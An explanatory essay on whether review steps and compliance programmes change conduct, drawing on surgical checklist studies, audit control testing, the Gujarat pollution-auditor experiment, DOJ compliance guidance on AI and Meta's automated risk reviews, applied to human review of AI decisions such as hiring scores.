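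The most detailed comparison comes from a Copenhagen operating theatre that records video and sound. In *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) watched 45 gynaecological operations and checked each of the 28 items on the hospital's version of the checklist against the patient's electronic record, where a nurse ticks them off.

| Share of items completed | On video | In the record |
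|---|---|---|
| Before the anaesthetic | 40% | 80% |
| Before the incision | 47% | 95% |
| Before leaving the theatre | 57% | 92% |
| All items | 47% | 89% |

In a typical operation, the nurse ticked about 25 items, but the team had said about 13 aloud. The team stopped for the first two checks in every operation, so an inspector who asked only whether those checks took place would have found perfect compliance. The check before the incision covers eight items, and in half of operations the team finished it in about 40 seconds or less.

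Møller and colleagues scored the videos strictly. They counted an item only if somebody said it aloud at the right moment, so a silent equipment check by the anaesthetist did not count. But everyone in the theatre had agreed to the recording, and people who know they are on camera probably do better than usual.

In 31 of the 45 records, the nurse had ticked nearly everything. In the other 14, much of the first section was blank, especially the anaesthetic team's items. An auditor would probably mark those 14 down, although the incomplete forms may be more accurate. A hospital that wants accurate records has to avoid punishing staff for leaving a box empty.

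In interviews for *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*, several staff said that colleagues marked the checklist as complete when it was not.

Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff completed the surgical checklist in full for only 39% of operations after it became mandatory. The odds of death for those patients were 77% lower than before the checklist was introduced, but they were no lower for patients whose checklist was partial or blank. These figures don't establish that completing the checklist saves lives, because a team rushing to save someone with a burst artery may skip the form, and such patients die more often whether or not it is completed. Urbach and colleagues think this probably explains much of the poor result for patients without a completed checklist.

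### Planted errors in the operating theatre

A team can also say every item aloud and still miss a mistake. Surgeons at a German children's surgery unit tested this with the equivalent of seeded cases. Before each operation, the senior surgeon reads out the patient's name, age, planned procedure and allergies while everyone else stops and listens. In 120 of 1,800 operations over 16 months, the surgeon deliberately got one detail wrong. The rest of the team did not know about the experiment.

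The surgeons had expected colleagues to catch more than 90% of the errors. They caught 54%, with a 95% interval of about 45% to 63%, even though the teams went through every part of the procedure in all 120 cases. Somebody spoke up about 77% of the errors in the child's sex, but only 30% of those in the child's age. (Some ages were off by only a year or two.)

Anaesthetists made 64% of the corrections, nurses 28%, trainee surgeons 6% and medical students 1%. Anaesthetists have their own information about the patient and, unlike trainees, do not work for the surgeon. The experiment can't distinguish people who missed an error from people who noticed it and kept quiet, and the surgeons did not ask afterwards. The ethics committee also required the surgeons to correct each error quickly, so a few objections may have come too late to count.

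This is the closest surgical parallel to AI review, because the team had to spot a wrong statement from a source that is nearly always right. The 54% catch rate is well above reviewer A's 30% in the earlier example, and rather good for a few seconds of listening. But the completion rate was 100%, so checking the forms would not have revealed the 46% of wrong statements that teams missed.

### Training people to use the list

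American hospitals for military veterans combined a checklist with a much larger programme. According to the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, staff learned to work as a team, challenge each other over safety risks and use a checklist to guide briefings before and after each operation. Coaches followed up every three months for a year.

Neily, Mills and colleagues, in *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality*, compared hospitals that had received the training with others still waiting for it. AHRQ reports that annual deaths fell by 18% at the 74 trained hospitals and by 7% at the 34 untrained ones. Because surgery tends to get safer anyway, looking only at the trained hospitals would overstate the programme's effect. A fairer estimate is around 11 percentage points.

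Hospitals were not randomly assigned to the training, so those that went first may have differed from those that waited. Deaths fell further the longer a hospital had been in the programme, which makes a real effect more likely. The checklist's share of that effect is unknown because every hospital that got the training also got the checklist.

South Carolina offered all 58 of its acute hospitals a voluntary programme that helped them adapt and introduce the checklist, and 14 completed it. Haynes and colleagues reported in *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (2017) that the death rate within 30 days of inpatient surgery fell from 3.38% in 2010 to 2.84% in 2013 at those 14 hospitals, while at the others it went from 3.50% to 3.71%.

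The two changes differ by 0.75 percentage points, and more than a quarter of that comes from the other hospitals apparently getting worse, which may be chance. A bigger problem is that the 14 hospitals selected themselves, first by joining the programme and then by finishing it. A hospital with the leadership to complete a multi-year programme is probably improving in other ways too. Given the Norwegian trial, South Carolina's result is believable, but the 22% relative difference likely overstates the effect.

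The support can be quite ordinary. ECRI (2014), an American patient safety organisation, describes a children's hospital that raised adherence to its surgical checklist from 30% to 96% of operations in two years. The hospital had originally expected surgeons to run the checklist without defining their role. It then involved staff in adapting the list, spelled out what each item meant and standardised how teams carried it out. This appears to be the project reported in *Multifaceted interventions improve adherence to the surgical checklist* (Rogers, Kao and colleagues, 2014), which Levy co-authored.

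An employer could copy most of this. The instruction "Review the applicant's score" is as vague as the hospital's original one. The employer could instead require recruiters to open the answers and name one that supports or contradicts the score before deciding. That would help with applications that recruiters currently never open, but it might not help with errors that a careful reader would also miss.

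### How an auditor tests a control

Accountants call any step meant to prevent or detect an error a *control*, and they assess it in two ways. *Design effectiveness* is whether the control would work if a competent person with enough authority carried it out as intended. *Operating effectiveness* is whether it worked that way in practice.

Suppose a finance manager must approve every invoice above $10,000. To test the design of this control, an auditor follows one invoice through the process, talks to the staff and looks at what the manager sees. If the screen shows only the supplier's name and the total, the design fails, because the manager cannot tell whether the goods arrived. If it also shows the order and the delivery note, the design may be sound.

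The auditor then tests how the control operated over the year. The American standard for public companies, AS 2201, lists four kinds of test, from the weakest evidence to the strongest:

1. asking the manager how the approval works
2. watching the manager approve some invoices
3. inspecting the documents for a sample of approvals
4. repeating the check on those invoices and comparing results

Under the standard, operating effectiveness is broader than compliance because the auditor also considers whether the manager has the authority and competence to do the job.

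An audit of sign-offs may not measure how often the reviewer catches errors. If an auditor inspects 25 invoice approvals and finds a signature on each, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 11% of approvals lack one. Suppose the auditor then repeats the manager's check and finds that all 25 invoices were correct. A manager who signs everything unread would usually pass this test too. If one invoice in 200 is wrong, a sample of 25 has an 88% chance of containing no wrong invoices.

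The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, saw this problem in managers' reviews and warned auditors in 2013 that a signature alone is little or no evidence that a review is effective. It wanted them to look at how the manager identifies, investigates and resolves unusual items. In the invoice example, the auditor would ask for the invoices that the manager queried and check how they were resolved. A manager who queried none in a year would need to explain why, though the suppliers might have made no mistakes.

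A commentary on the legal analysis website Mondaq applies the same distinctions to AI. It separates the control a policy describes, the mechanism that makes it work, and the evidence that it worked in a particular case. A policy may say that people review AI outputs, while the reviewer has several hundred items to clear by the end of the day. The commentary adds that authority has to be practical, so the auditor should ask about incentives as well as permissions.

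In the example of the recruiter with the red scores, the review step fails in operation, although its design looks acceptable because the answers are one click away. An auditor would miss this failure by inspecting 25 log entries, but would find it quickly by sitting beside the recruiter for an hour or asking which red applicants the recruiter had ever advanced.

### Fraud checklists that made auditors less suspicious

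Auditors use checklists of warning signs of fraud, such as a dominant chief executive or managers whose pay depends on hitting a profit target. Karen Pincus tested one in *The efficacy of a red flags questionnaire for assessing the possibility of fraud* (1989). Practising auditors judged how likely fraud was at a company after reading a case in which managers either had or hadn't committed it. Only some of the auditors had the questionnaire.

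Auditors who used the questionnaire considered more warning signs of fraud and were more consistent with one another in which signs they considered, as audit firms intend. The questionnaire made no significant difference to their judgement of the honest company, but auditors without it were better at recognising the risk of fraud at the fraudulent one.

Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools in a Fraud Setting*, gave 69 auditors a case based on a real fraud. Those with a standard risk checklist rated the risk lower than those without one. Auditors given a standard list of audit tests planned a less effective investigation than those who had to devise their own.

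One explanation is that the many absent warning signs on a long list reassure auditors too much. Suppose a fraudulent company shows five of the 40 signs on a list. Each of the five is three times as common in fraudulent companies as in honest ones, and each of the 35 absent signs lowers the odds of fraud by only 5%. If the signs are independent, the odds of fraud rise about 40-fold (3⁵ × 0.95³⁵). An auditor who counts ticks will see only five out of 40 and miss this, while one who reads the file and is struck by the five signs may notice it.

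Asare and Wright used only a fraudulent company, so their experiment could not measure false alarms, just as a study of AI oversight that measures only the catch rate misses false overrides. A tool that lowered suspicion of every company would look bad in their experiment, even if most companies are honest and needless investigations are expensive. Pincus's experiment is more convincing on this point because it included an honest company and the questionnaire brought no benefit there.

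Other studies suggest that the form of the aid matters. Eining, Jones and Loebbecke (1997) compared a checklist with a statistical model and an interactive expert system. Auditors using the expert system were better at telling high-risk cases from low-risk ones. Wilks and Zimbelman (2004) had auditors judge managers' incentives, opportunities and attitudes separately before giving an overall rating. This made them more responsive to evidence about incentives and opportunities, but apparently only when that evidence pointed to low risk, where responsiveness is less useful for catching fraud.

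Checklists do not always make experts worse. A surgical checklist reminds people to do things they already know how to do, such as giving an antibiotic. A fraud checklist is meant to help someone reach a judgement that depends on how a few signs fit together. Much AI review requires the same kind of judgement. A form that makes a recruiter tick off 12 possible faults in a score would document the review, but it might leave the recruiter more confident in a bad score.

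### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The auditors in those experiments were presumably trying to get the answer right, but many pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat were not. Industrial plants there had to hire outside auditors to measure their emissions and send the results to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high emissions could expect to lose the client.

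Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator and 473 plants. Roughly half carried on as before. For the rest, the researchers made several changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a fixed fee high enough to cover proper measurement.
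- Independent technicians returned to a random sample of plants to repeat the readings.
- In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but independent measurements found that 59% did. Many reported readings were just under the limit, a pattern that honest measurement would not produce. The regulator could learn almost nothing from the completed paperwork about which plants were breaking the law.

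With the changes, auditors became about 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. The plants also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the usual spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. This is rare evidence that a better check changed the outcome as well as the report. The study used random assignment and measurements that the auditors did not control.

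The researchers made all the changes at the same plants, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. But some auditors worked for plants in both groups, and they reported more truthfully where the new rules applied. Neither better training nor a more honest set of auditors can explain that difference, since the same people did both sets of audits and must already have known how to take a reading.

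The remaining plausible causes are the random assignment, the source and size of the fee, and the repeat measurements. A randomly assigned auditor can't lose the client by reporting a violation, a higher fee pays for visiting the chimney, and a repeat reading can expose a false one. The bonus for accuracy started a year after the other changes, but comparing the two years reveals little about its effect, because by then the auditors had also had a year to learn that the repeat measurements were real. Separating these effects would take several groups of plants, each with a different combination of changes.

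In a companion experiment, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same four researchers worked with the regulator to double the rate of official inspections at randomly chosen plants, but compliance rose only slightly. Inspectors already concentrated on the plants they suspected, and the extra random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits they targeted themselves.

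### Applying this to AI review

Comparing the record with video is the method that applies most directly to AI oversight, and an equivalent check is cheaper in an office than in an operating theatre. A log of which answers a recruiter opened, and for how long, would show which recorded reviews could not have happened.

Surgical death rates are a poor guide to the effects of human review of AI. The WHO checklist works partly by making sure that patients get antibiotics, and approving an AI recommendation involves no comparable treatment. Surgical teams also include several professionals with separate knowledge of the patient, whereas most AI reviewers work alone and get much of their information about the case from the system they are checking. The evidence from the German anaesthetists suggests that a second person with independent information would be more useful than another signature from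 someone junior to the first reviewer.

Repeat measurements were possible in Gujarat because a technician could return to a chimney within weeks and find roughly the same smoke. An employer has no similar way to check how good an employee a rejected applicant would have been. The employer could have a second recruiter judge a random sample of applications without seeing the scores, but when the two recruiters disagree, either may be wrong. Seeded cases avoid this problem, but their errors are invented.

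The pollution auditors in Gujarat also knew the truth and had reasons to hide it, so changing their incentives was enough to get them to report it. A bonus won't help a reviewer who can't tell that a score is wrong. Before copying Gujarat's reforms, an organisation would need to know whether its reviewers can't spot errors or have reasons not to report them. One way to find out is to plant errors and vary how much credit reviewers get for catching them.

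The Gujarat design applies most clearly to the auditors who assess AI systems. Under New York City's hiring law, the employer commissions the bias audit of its own tool. The city could instead assign auditors at random, pay them from a pool funded by employers and have someone repeat a sample of the tests. Auditors would then have much less reason to please the employer. It is less clear that employers would fix their tools. Gujarat's plants knew the regulator could shut them down, whereas New York City's inspectors found one possible breach where the state's auditors found 17.

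## Which company compliance programmes changed conduct

The Gujarat reforms applied to outside auditors. Companies also try to control their own staff through *compliance programmes*, the policies, courses, committees and reporting lines meant to keep employees within the law. Most large companies have one, so the useful studies compare companies whose programmes differ. These studies don't cover AI, but they follow companies for years and measure promotion, pollution and bank losses, not just whether forms were completed.

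### A course or somebody's job

American employers have tried several ways of bringing more women and black employees into management. Some train managers about bias or grade them on their diversity record. Others set annual goals, appoint a full-time official or form a committee to monitor progress. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) followed 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002 to see which of these worked. They used each workplace's annual federal report on the race and sex of its staff, and asked its personnel manager when each programme had begun. They then compared each workplace before and after each programme began, allowing for national trends and for changes in factors such as workplace size and the local workforce.

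The table gives the change in the odds that a manager belonged to each group. A dash means the change was not statistically significant.

| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Affirmative action plan with annual goals | +9% | – | +4% |
| Mentoring | – | +24% | – |
| Networking | +8% | – | −9% |
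| Grading managers on diversity | +6% | – | −8% |
| Diversity training | – | −7% | – |

Some of the large percentages describe small changes. In the average workplace that set up a committee, black women went from 1.4% to 1.8% of managers, which would mean 18 instead of 14 in a company with 1,000 managers.

A committee, a full-time official or a plan meant that somebody had to check the figures regularly and answer for them, whereas a course only told managers about bias. By 2002, 63% of the workplaces had a plan, often because federal rules required one. Courses were the most common of the programmes that the government did not require. They were used at 39% of the workplaces, while 19% had a committee and 11% had full-time staff.

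The same kind of course had opposite effects at companies with and without federal contracts. Federal contractors must follow the government's affirmative action rules and usually put someone in charge of meeting them. After training, the odds at contractors rose by about 11% for white women and 9% for black men, while the odds at other companies fell by about 9% for white women and 11% for black women. Kalev and colleagues suggest that having someone responsible explains the difference, although contractors' managers may also have expected a government inspection.

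The main doubt about these results is that an employer may set up a committee because it has already decided to promote more women, so the effect of that decision would be wrongly attributed to the committee. Kalev and colleagues added markers for the two or three years before each programme began, to pick up any event that might have prompted both the programme and the promotions, and the results held. They also held among employers that all eventually adopted the programme. Neither check can rule out a cause that appears at about the same time as the programme, such as a new chief executive who sets up a committee and starts promoting women a month later.

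For an employer worried about recruiters' rejections of applicants marked red, the study's findings support making one person responsible for what happens to those applicants, rather than buying a course on automation bias. Monthly figures would show how many answers recruiters opened and how many candidates they advanced. The study doesn't establish that the person responsible needs a veto, because the researchers recorded whether a committee existed but not whether it could overrule anyone.

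### Promises, inspections and certificates

Holding a federal contract brought no improvement by itself, even though contractors must write affirmative action plans. After a government compliance review, however, the odds rose by about 8% for both white women and black men. In *Enforcement of Civil Rights Law in Private Workplaces*, Kalev and Dobbin (2006) found that these reviews had a more lasting effect than discrimination lawsuits, which they attribute to changes in employers' routines. But if officials chose employers with unusually bad figures, some of those employers would probably have improved without a review.

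Regulators who can't inspect every company often accept a company's promise to police itself. In the 1990s the US Environmental Protection Agency began reducing penalties for companies that looked for their own violations and reported them. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to find out when plants that made this promise later complied better.

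Short and Toffel found that plants were more likely to keep a promise to self-regulate if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely if they had made the promise under an explicit threat of punishment. A company that signs under threat may want only to make the threat go away, while one that signs freely and then sees inspectors regularly has a reason to keep its promise. Plants with poor records were also significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace enforcement.

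Short and Toffel found that plants with bad records that made promises under pressure were the least likely to follow through. This is a problem for regulators, who tend to ask for promises from such companies. A company with a bad record that adds human review of its AI under pressure after a scandal resembles these plants. However, the evidence is observational. Plants chose whether to make the promise, and regulators chose whom to watch, so well-run plants in strict districts could account for part of the pattern. Inspectors also deter violations as well as find them, so compliance is hard to measure where they visit most.

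To be certified to ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, a company must show an outside auditor that it has an environmental policy, goals, procedures and internal audits, but the standard sets no limit on pollution. ISO 42001 applies a similar approach to the management of AI.

Aravind and Christmann (2011) compared certified companies that used their management system seriously with certified companies that didn't. According to Ferron Vilchez (2016), companies that had put little time or money into maintaining and updating their systems did not differ significantly in environmental performance from companies with no certificate. Their certificates were legitimate, since an auditor had found the required documents, but the gap between certification and daily use is a case of decoupling. A company that looks after its management system probably looks after its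 machinery too, so part of the serious users' better performance may come from good management in general.

The result also explains why buyers learn little about a particular supplier from the average effect of certification. Suppose half of certified companies use the system seriously and pollute 20% less, while the rest pollute as much as before. The average reduction would be 10%, although no company cut its pollution by that amount. To find out which half a supplier belongs to, a buyer could ask what the supplier last changed because of an internal audit.

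### The standing of the risk officer

Banks employ risk managers to say when a loan or a trade is too risky, and before the 2008 financial crisis these managers had much more standing at some banks than at others. Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of how the 74 largest listed American bank holding companies organised risk management. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was among the best-paid executives and earned more relative to the chief executive, and if the board's risk committee was experienced and active.

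Banks with a high score in 2006 held fewer privately issued mortgage-backed securities, the investments that did much of the damage, when the crisis began. They also had lower downside risk in 2007 and 2008. The *Journal of Finance* version of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* includes a longer study, covering 1995 to 2010. Banks that scored higher in one year had lower *tail risk* (roughly the size of their losses on the worst days) in the next, and they also earned a higher return on their assets.

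A bank with a powerful risk officer may take less risk only because a cautious board both appointed the officer and avoided dangerous investments. Ellul and Yerramilli reduced this problem by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of constant differences in caution between banks. They also tried to account for the possibility that a bank's risk influenced its choice of controls. But if a board became more cautious and then promoted its risk officer, the figures would look the same even if the officer had no effect.

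Simply having a committee seems to matter less. In *Why do bank boards have risk committees?*, Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2021) found that banks did not become less risky on average after setting up a board risk committee, which American law later required at bank holding companies with more than $10 billion in assets. In their theory, a committee can still be valuable to a bank without lowering its risk, since a board may want to take risks that it understands.

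The two studies measure different things, and they are compatible if a committee reduces risk only when its members and the risk officer have influence. That would support the banking supervisors' insistence that effective challenge requires standing. But pay is only a sign of standing. If a company doubled the salary of its head of AI review but still ignored that person's advice, its score on an index like this one would improve without any reduction in risk.

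### Plans that nobody rejects

The strongest evidence that paperwork can change conduct comes from American factories. In the late 1980s and 1990s, 14 states required plants to write plans for preventing pollution. The plants had to review their production processes and set goals and procedures for reducing risk, but the states did not prescribe methods or results. Coglianese and Nash (2006) call such rules management-based because they are meant to change how a company manages itself. Their examples include Responsible Care, the chemical industry's own scheme, under which managers assess the risk of accidents and write emergency plans but don't have to adopt any particular technology.

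Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared about 31,000 plants in states with and without planning laws. The laws cut reported releases of toxic chemicals by nearly 30%, but the difference was no longer detectable after about six years.

A reduction of this size more likely came from preparing and signing the plans. Reviewers' rejections of bad plans can't explain it, because the laws didn't depend on rejection. An engineer who has to write down where a plant's solvent goes may find that a tenth of it evaporates from an open tank. A lid would save the company money on solvent, but nobody had suggested one because measuring the loss had never been anyone's task. A manager who then signs the plan sees the figure and may ask about it the following year.

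This would also explain why the effect faded, since a plant can cover its tanks only once. Alternatively, staff may have started copying the previous year's plan, or plants in other states may have found the same savings later, in which case planning only brought the savings forward. The explanation matters to a regulator because fresh plans would help if staff had been copying old ones, but would achieve little if the cheap improvements had run out.

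States that pass planning laws may also take other environmental measures, such as giving plants technical advice, and Bennear's comparison may not separate their effects from the plans' effects. Plants also report their own releases, and only for chemicals they use in large enough quantities. A plant whose use drops just below the threshold disappears from the data, which can make a small reduction look like a large one.

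Affirmative action plans also worked even though their targets weren't enforced. Kalev and colleagues cite Jonathan Leonard's study of 3,091 federal contractors, whose hiring goals were so optimistic that virtually no employer met them. The goals still raised the hiring of women and black men, although an auditor who compared each plan with its result would have recorded almost all of them as failures.

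Companies write documents about AI, such as impact assessments before a launch. These assessments can be useful even if a committee has approved every one for three years, because a team may fix problems before the committee meets. For example, a team that has to report its tool's error rate for older applicants may calculate that rate for the first time, find it too high and fix the tool. This can happen only if the form requires a measurement, because a team can describe its "commitment to fairness" without learning anything about the tool.

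A company could test whether the assessments help by introducing them to product teams in random order and comparing the faults that customers later find. It should repeat the comparison after several years, because the effect of the pollution plans faded.

### Appointing someone to disagree

Committees often approve proposals because nobody wants to be the person who objects. One remedy is to appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the proposal, whatever they think of it.

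*Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan, 1986) reports a laboratory experiment in which small groups of business students worked on a company's problems. Some groups discussed the case until they agreed. In others, half the group wrote recommendations, the other half attacked them, and the two halves revised the plan until everyone could accept it. In a third set, one half wrote a rival plan based on opposite assumptions. Judges rated the recommendations from both kinds of organised conflict above those from groups that had simply sought agreement. But the students who had sought agreement were happier with their groups and accepted the decisions more readily, so participants' satisfaction was a poor guide to the quality of the recommendations.

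In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared assigned critics with real ones. Groups discussed a case with one member arguing a minority position, who either believed it or had openly been given the role of devil's advocate. Groups with a real dissenter produced more and better ideas, even when the others knew that the devil's advocate personally held the view. In a related experiment, Nemeth and colleagues found that a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for what they already believed.

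One plausible reason is that people can discount an objection they know someone had to make. They don't have to wonder whether the appointed critic knows something they don't, and the critic will stop when the meeting ends. A colleague who risks looking foolish or disloyal by objecting is harder to dismiss.

The two sets of results do not conflict, because Schweiger and colleagues compared organised criticism with a search for agreement, while Nemeth and colleagues compared it with sincere disagreement. An appointed critic may therefore be better than none but worse than a colleague with real doubts. Both experiments randomly assigned people to groups, so we can be fairly confident that the method of discussion caused the differences seen in the laboratory. Whether the findings apply in a company is less clear. Students who will never meet again lose nothing by disagreeing, and judges' ratings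 of a plan do not show whether it would have succeeded.

A company that names a "challenger" for each AI launch can record a challenge every time, whether or not anyone had doubts. The experiments suggest looking first for people who have doubts. Committee members could write down their concerns before the meeting, without seeing each other's, and the chair could ask whoever has the most serious one to present it. Comparing these notes with the minutes would also show how much disagreement members hold back in the meeting. If members privately object to eight proposals out of 20 and the minutes record one objection, the company's main problem is that members don't voice their objections. If they privately object to none, it may be worth appointing a critic or adding a member who has independent information, as the German anaesthetists did.

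Unlike someone who plays devil's advocate for an afternoon, the full-time staff in Kalev and colleagues' study and the senior risk officers at the banks had time to collect evidence and could raise the same objection again the next month. No experiment has compared a permanent challenger with a one-off devil's advocate.

### How prosecutors look for a paper programme

American prosecutors have to judge whether a company's compliance programme works or exists only for show, because a company with an effective programme can receive more lenient treatment. National Law Review's *DOJ Issues New Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* (2026) describes a March 2026 policy under which the Department of Justice will normally decline to prosecute a company that reports its own misconduct, cooperates fully and promptly puts matters right, which includes having an effective programme.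 A company that narrowly misses these conditions may still be fined 50% to 75% less than the bottom of its fine range. Companies therefore have a strong reason to have an effective programme, or at least one that looks effective to prosecutors.

Under the Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), prosecutors ask three main questions about a compliance programme. They ask whether it is well designed, whether the company applies it in good faith with enough resources and power, and whether it works in practice. The first and third questions resemble an auditor's tests of design and operating effectiveness. The second is about governance and leads to detailed questions about the seniority of compliance staff and their access to the board. Prosecutors should also ask whether the company ever stopped, changed or looked harder at a deal because compliance staff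 had raised concerns.

That last question is better than asking for the compliance committee's minutes, but the answer needs context. "None" might mean that managers ignore the compliance staff or that they anticipate the objections. Prosecutors can learn more from the objections and how managers responded to them. If compliance staff objected to 12 deals and managers dropped or changed nine, the staff had influence, but if all 12 went ahead unchanged, they probably had very little.

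The department added questions about AI in September 2024. Among other things, prosecutors ask what standard of human decision-making a company uses to judge its AI, and how it enforces accountability for its use. Nicole Argentieri, then head of the Criminal Division, gave "false approvals and documentation generated by AI" as an example of a new risk, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Gives Prosecutors AI Risk Assessment Rules for Company Talks*. If software can instantly write a convincing reason for every approval, written reasons are much weaker evidence that anyone thought about the case.

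On 3 December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) announced further guidance for companies that develop or use AI. The new memo supplements the 2024 document and creates no new legal duties. When a company hands work over to AI, prosecutors should examine what the company allowed the system to do, who was responsible for overseeing it, and whether the controls were a reasonable response to the risks. This is the memo's most direct statement about review steps. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that permissions built into the software and instructions to "follow the law" are not enough to establish that a programme is effective.

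The memo also covers records. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that changes the price in a supplier's contract, emails the supplier and places the order overnight. If prosecutors later investigate the deal, they will ask whether the company's records "permit a reliable account" of people's instructions, decisions and warnings, and of what the system did. They may question the company's choice of *zero data retention*, which means the AI provider doesn't store prompts and outputs. A company may have chosen it to protect customers' privacy, so prosecutors are to consider whether the choice was reasonable given the risks and whether the company kept other evidence.

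A log of a recruiter's clicks would not meet this standard, because it contains neither the basis for the score nor any warning the recruiter received. The third of the older questions, whether the programme works in practice, covers whether the recruiter read the applications.

Under the memo, prosecutors may give credit to a programme that fails to prevent misconduct if it devoted suitable attention and resources to the risks, and early detection counts strongly in a company's favour. It is sensible to judge a reviewer the same way, since even a good one misses some errors. It is too early to know how prosecutors will apply the memo. They also see a programme only after they suspect a crime, so they learn little about empty programmes at companies that have not come under suspicion.

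The approach may also discourage measurement. A company that seeds its reviewers' queues and finds a catch rate of 30% has created a document that prosecutors can demand, which it could have avoided by never testing them. The memo reduces this risk somewhat because, as Robinson reports, a prosecutor's finding that a company's controls are deficient does not prove criminal intent under most statutes. A company that found a low catch rate and then gave its reviewers more time could also use the result as evidence of a working programme, but one that changed nothing might have been legally safer if it had not measured the rate.

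## Whether reviewers inside AI companies can stop a launch

Most companies that use AI say that people check its output. For its *AI Adoption Research*, the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) surveyed 3,500 businesses by phone between February and May 2025 and asked the 700 that used AI how much human input or checking they applied to its outputs. Of these, 67% answered "significant", 17% "some", 10% "a little" and 2% none, and the rest said that it varied or that they didn't know. DSIT highlights the combined 84% who answered "significant" or "some".

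These answers cannot show whether the checking changed anything, because a company that corrects many errors and one that corrects none could both truthfully answer "significant". The interviewers also asked to speak to the person responsible for technology, who may not know how colleagues use ChatGPT.

In DSIT's follow-up interviews, most businesses said that someone always reviewed the AI's outputs, but this was usually the person who had requested them, and only a few businesses had a specific procedure. At one very small firm, whoever used ChatGPT to write a blog post also proofread it. That is reasonable for a blog post, because the writer knows the subject and can change every word. It would be a poor way to check a risky product, because the reviewer would also be the person who wanted to release it.

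The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of its new guidance, cites DSIT's figures and concludes that oversight practices vary widely. It also suggests that fully automated decisions are rare because many systems keep some human involvement, and notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support". That reasoning depends on organisations describing their systems correctly, but the ICO's recruitment inquiry found that many employers probably did not.

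### Who could delay a launch

By about 2020, several large technology companies employed specialists in "responsible AI" to look for faults in products before launch. Two interview studies from that period examined what influence these specialists had.

Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, interviewed 26 practitioners. Many said their companies dealt with AI harms mainly after bad publicity or other outside pressure. Some worked on these harms on top of another job, and their companies often judged them by performance measures that did not fit that work. When discussing what they wanted for the future, practitioners mentioned the ability to veto an AI system.

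Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. These workers had to persuade product teams whose main goal was to launch. Their companies rewarded measurable results, but they struggled to quantify harms that had not happened. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships they relied on to persuade others. Lacking formal authority, they took considerable personal risk when they raised problems, particularly if they came from marginalised backgrounds. Ali and colleagues describe the result as decoupling, in Meyer and Rowan's sense of the term.

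Both studies are small, and frustrated employees may have been more willing to talk. Neither includes a count of launches that reviewers delayed, and the managers who overruled these workers might have described the same disputes differently. Both studies also predate today's AI agents. *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* (Clyde, 2021), an opinion essay from the same period, gives an example of researchers who evidently had access to the person in charge but no control over the product. Their research on how Facebook's algorithms spread extremism reached Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, who decided against adequate changes.

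More recent evidence comes mainly from leaked documents and public disputes, and two companies account for much of it.

### Automated risk review at Meta

The US Federal Trade Commission has supervised Meta since 2012, and current and former employees say this obliged the company to review products for privacy risks. In February 2025, The Information's *Meta Curbs Privacy Teams’ Sway Over Product Releases* described an internal post that gave privacy teams less authority to delay launches. Product teams would have the final say over which privacy risks were acceptable and whether to release a product.

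Three months later Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, reported for the American broadcaster NPR that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Previously, an update could not go out to billions of users until risk assessors had approved it. The documents that NPR obtained describe a different process:

1. The product team fills in a questionnaire about its project.
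2. In most cases it receives an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and the requirements for dealing with them.
3. The team itself confirms that it has met the requirements, and launches.
4. People still review some projects by hand, such as those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default.

Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle novel and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, objected more strongly in *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, an article from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy staff. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said. He said that people write rules in advance, for example on deleting data, that software applies them, and that anything the rules do not cover goes to a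 person.

Sherman has a point, because software that checks every product will probably enforce a rule such as "delete this kind of data after 90 days" better than a reviewer who has to remember it. The people who wrote the rule would then influence thousands of launches without attending a meeting. But the rule can stop a launch only if someone other than the product team decides whether the product complies, and in NPR's account the product team confirms this itself. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that the company evaluates product teams partly on how quickly they launch, and that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks".

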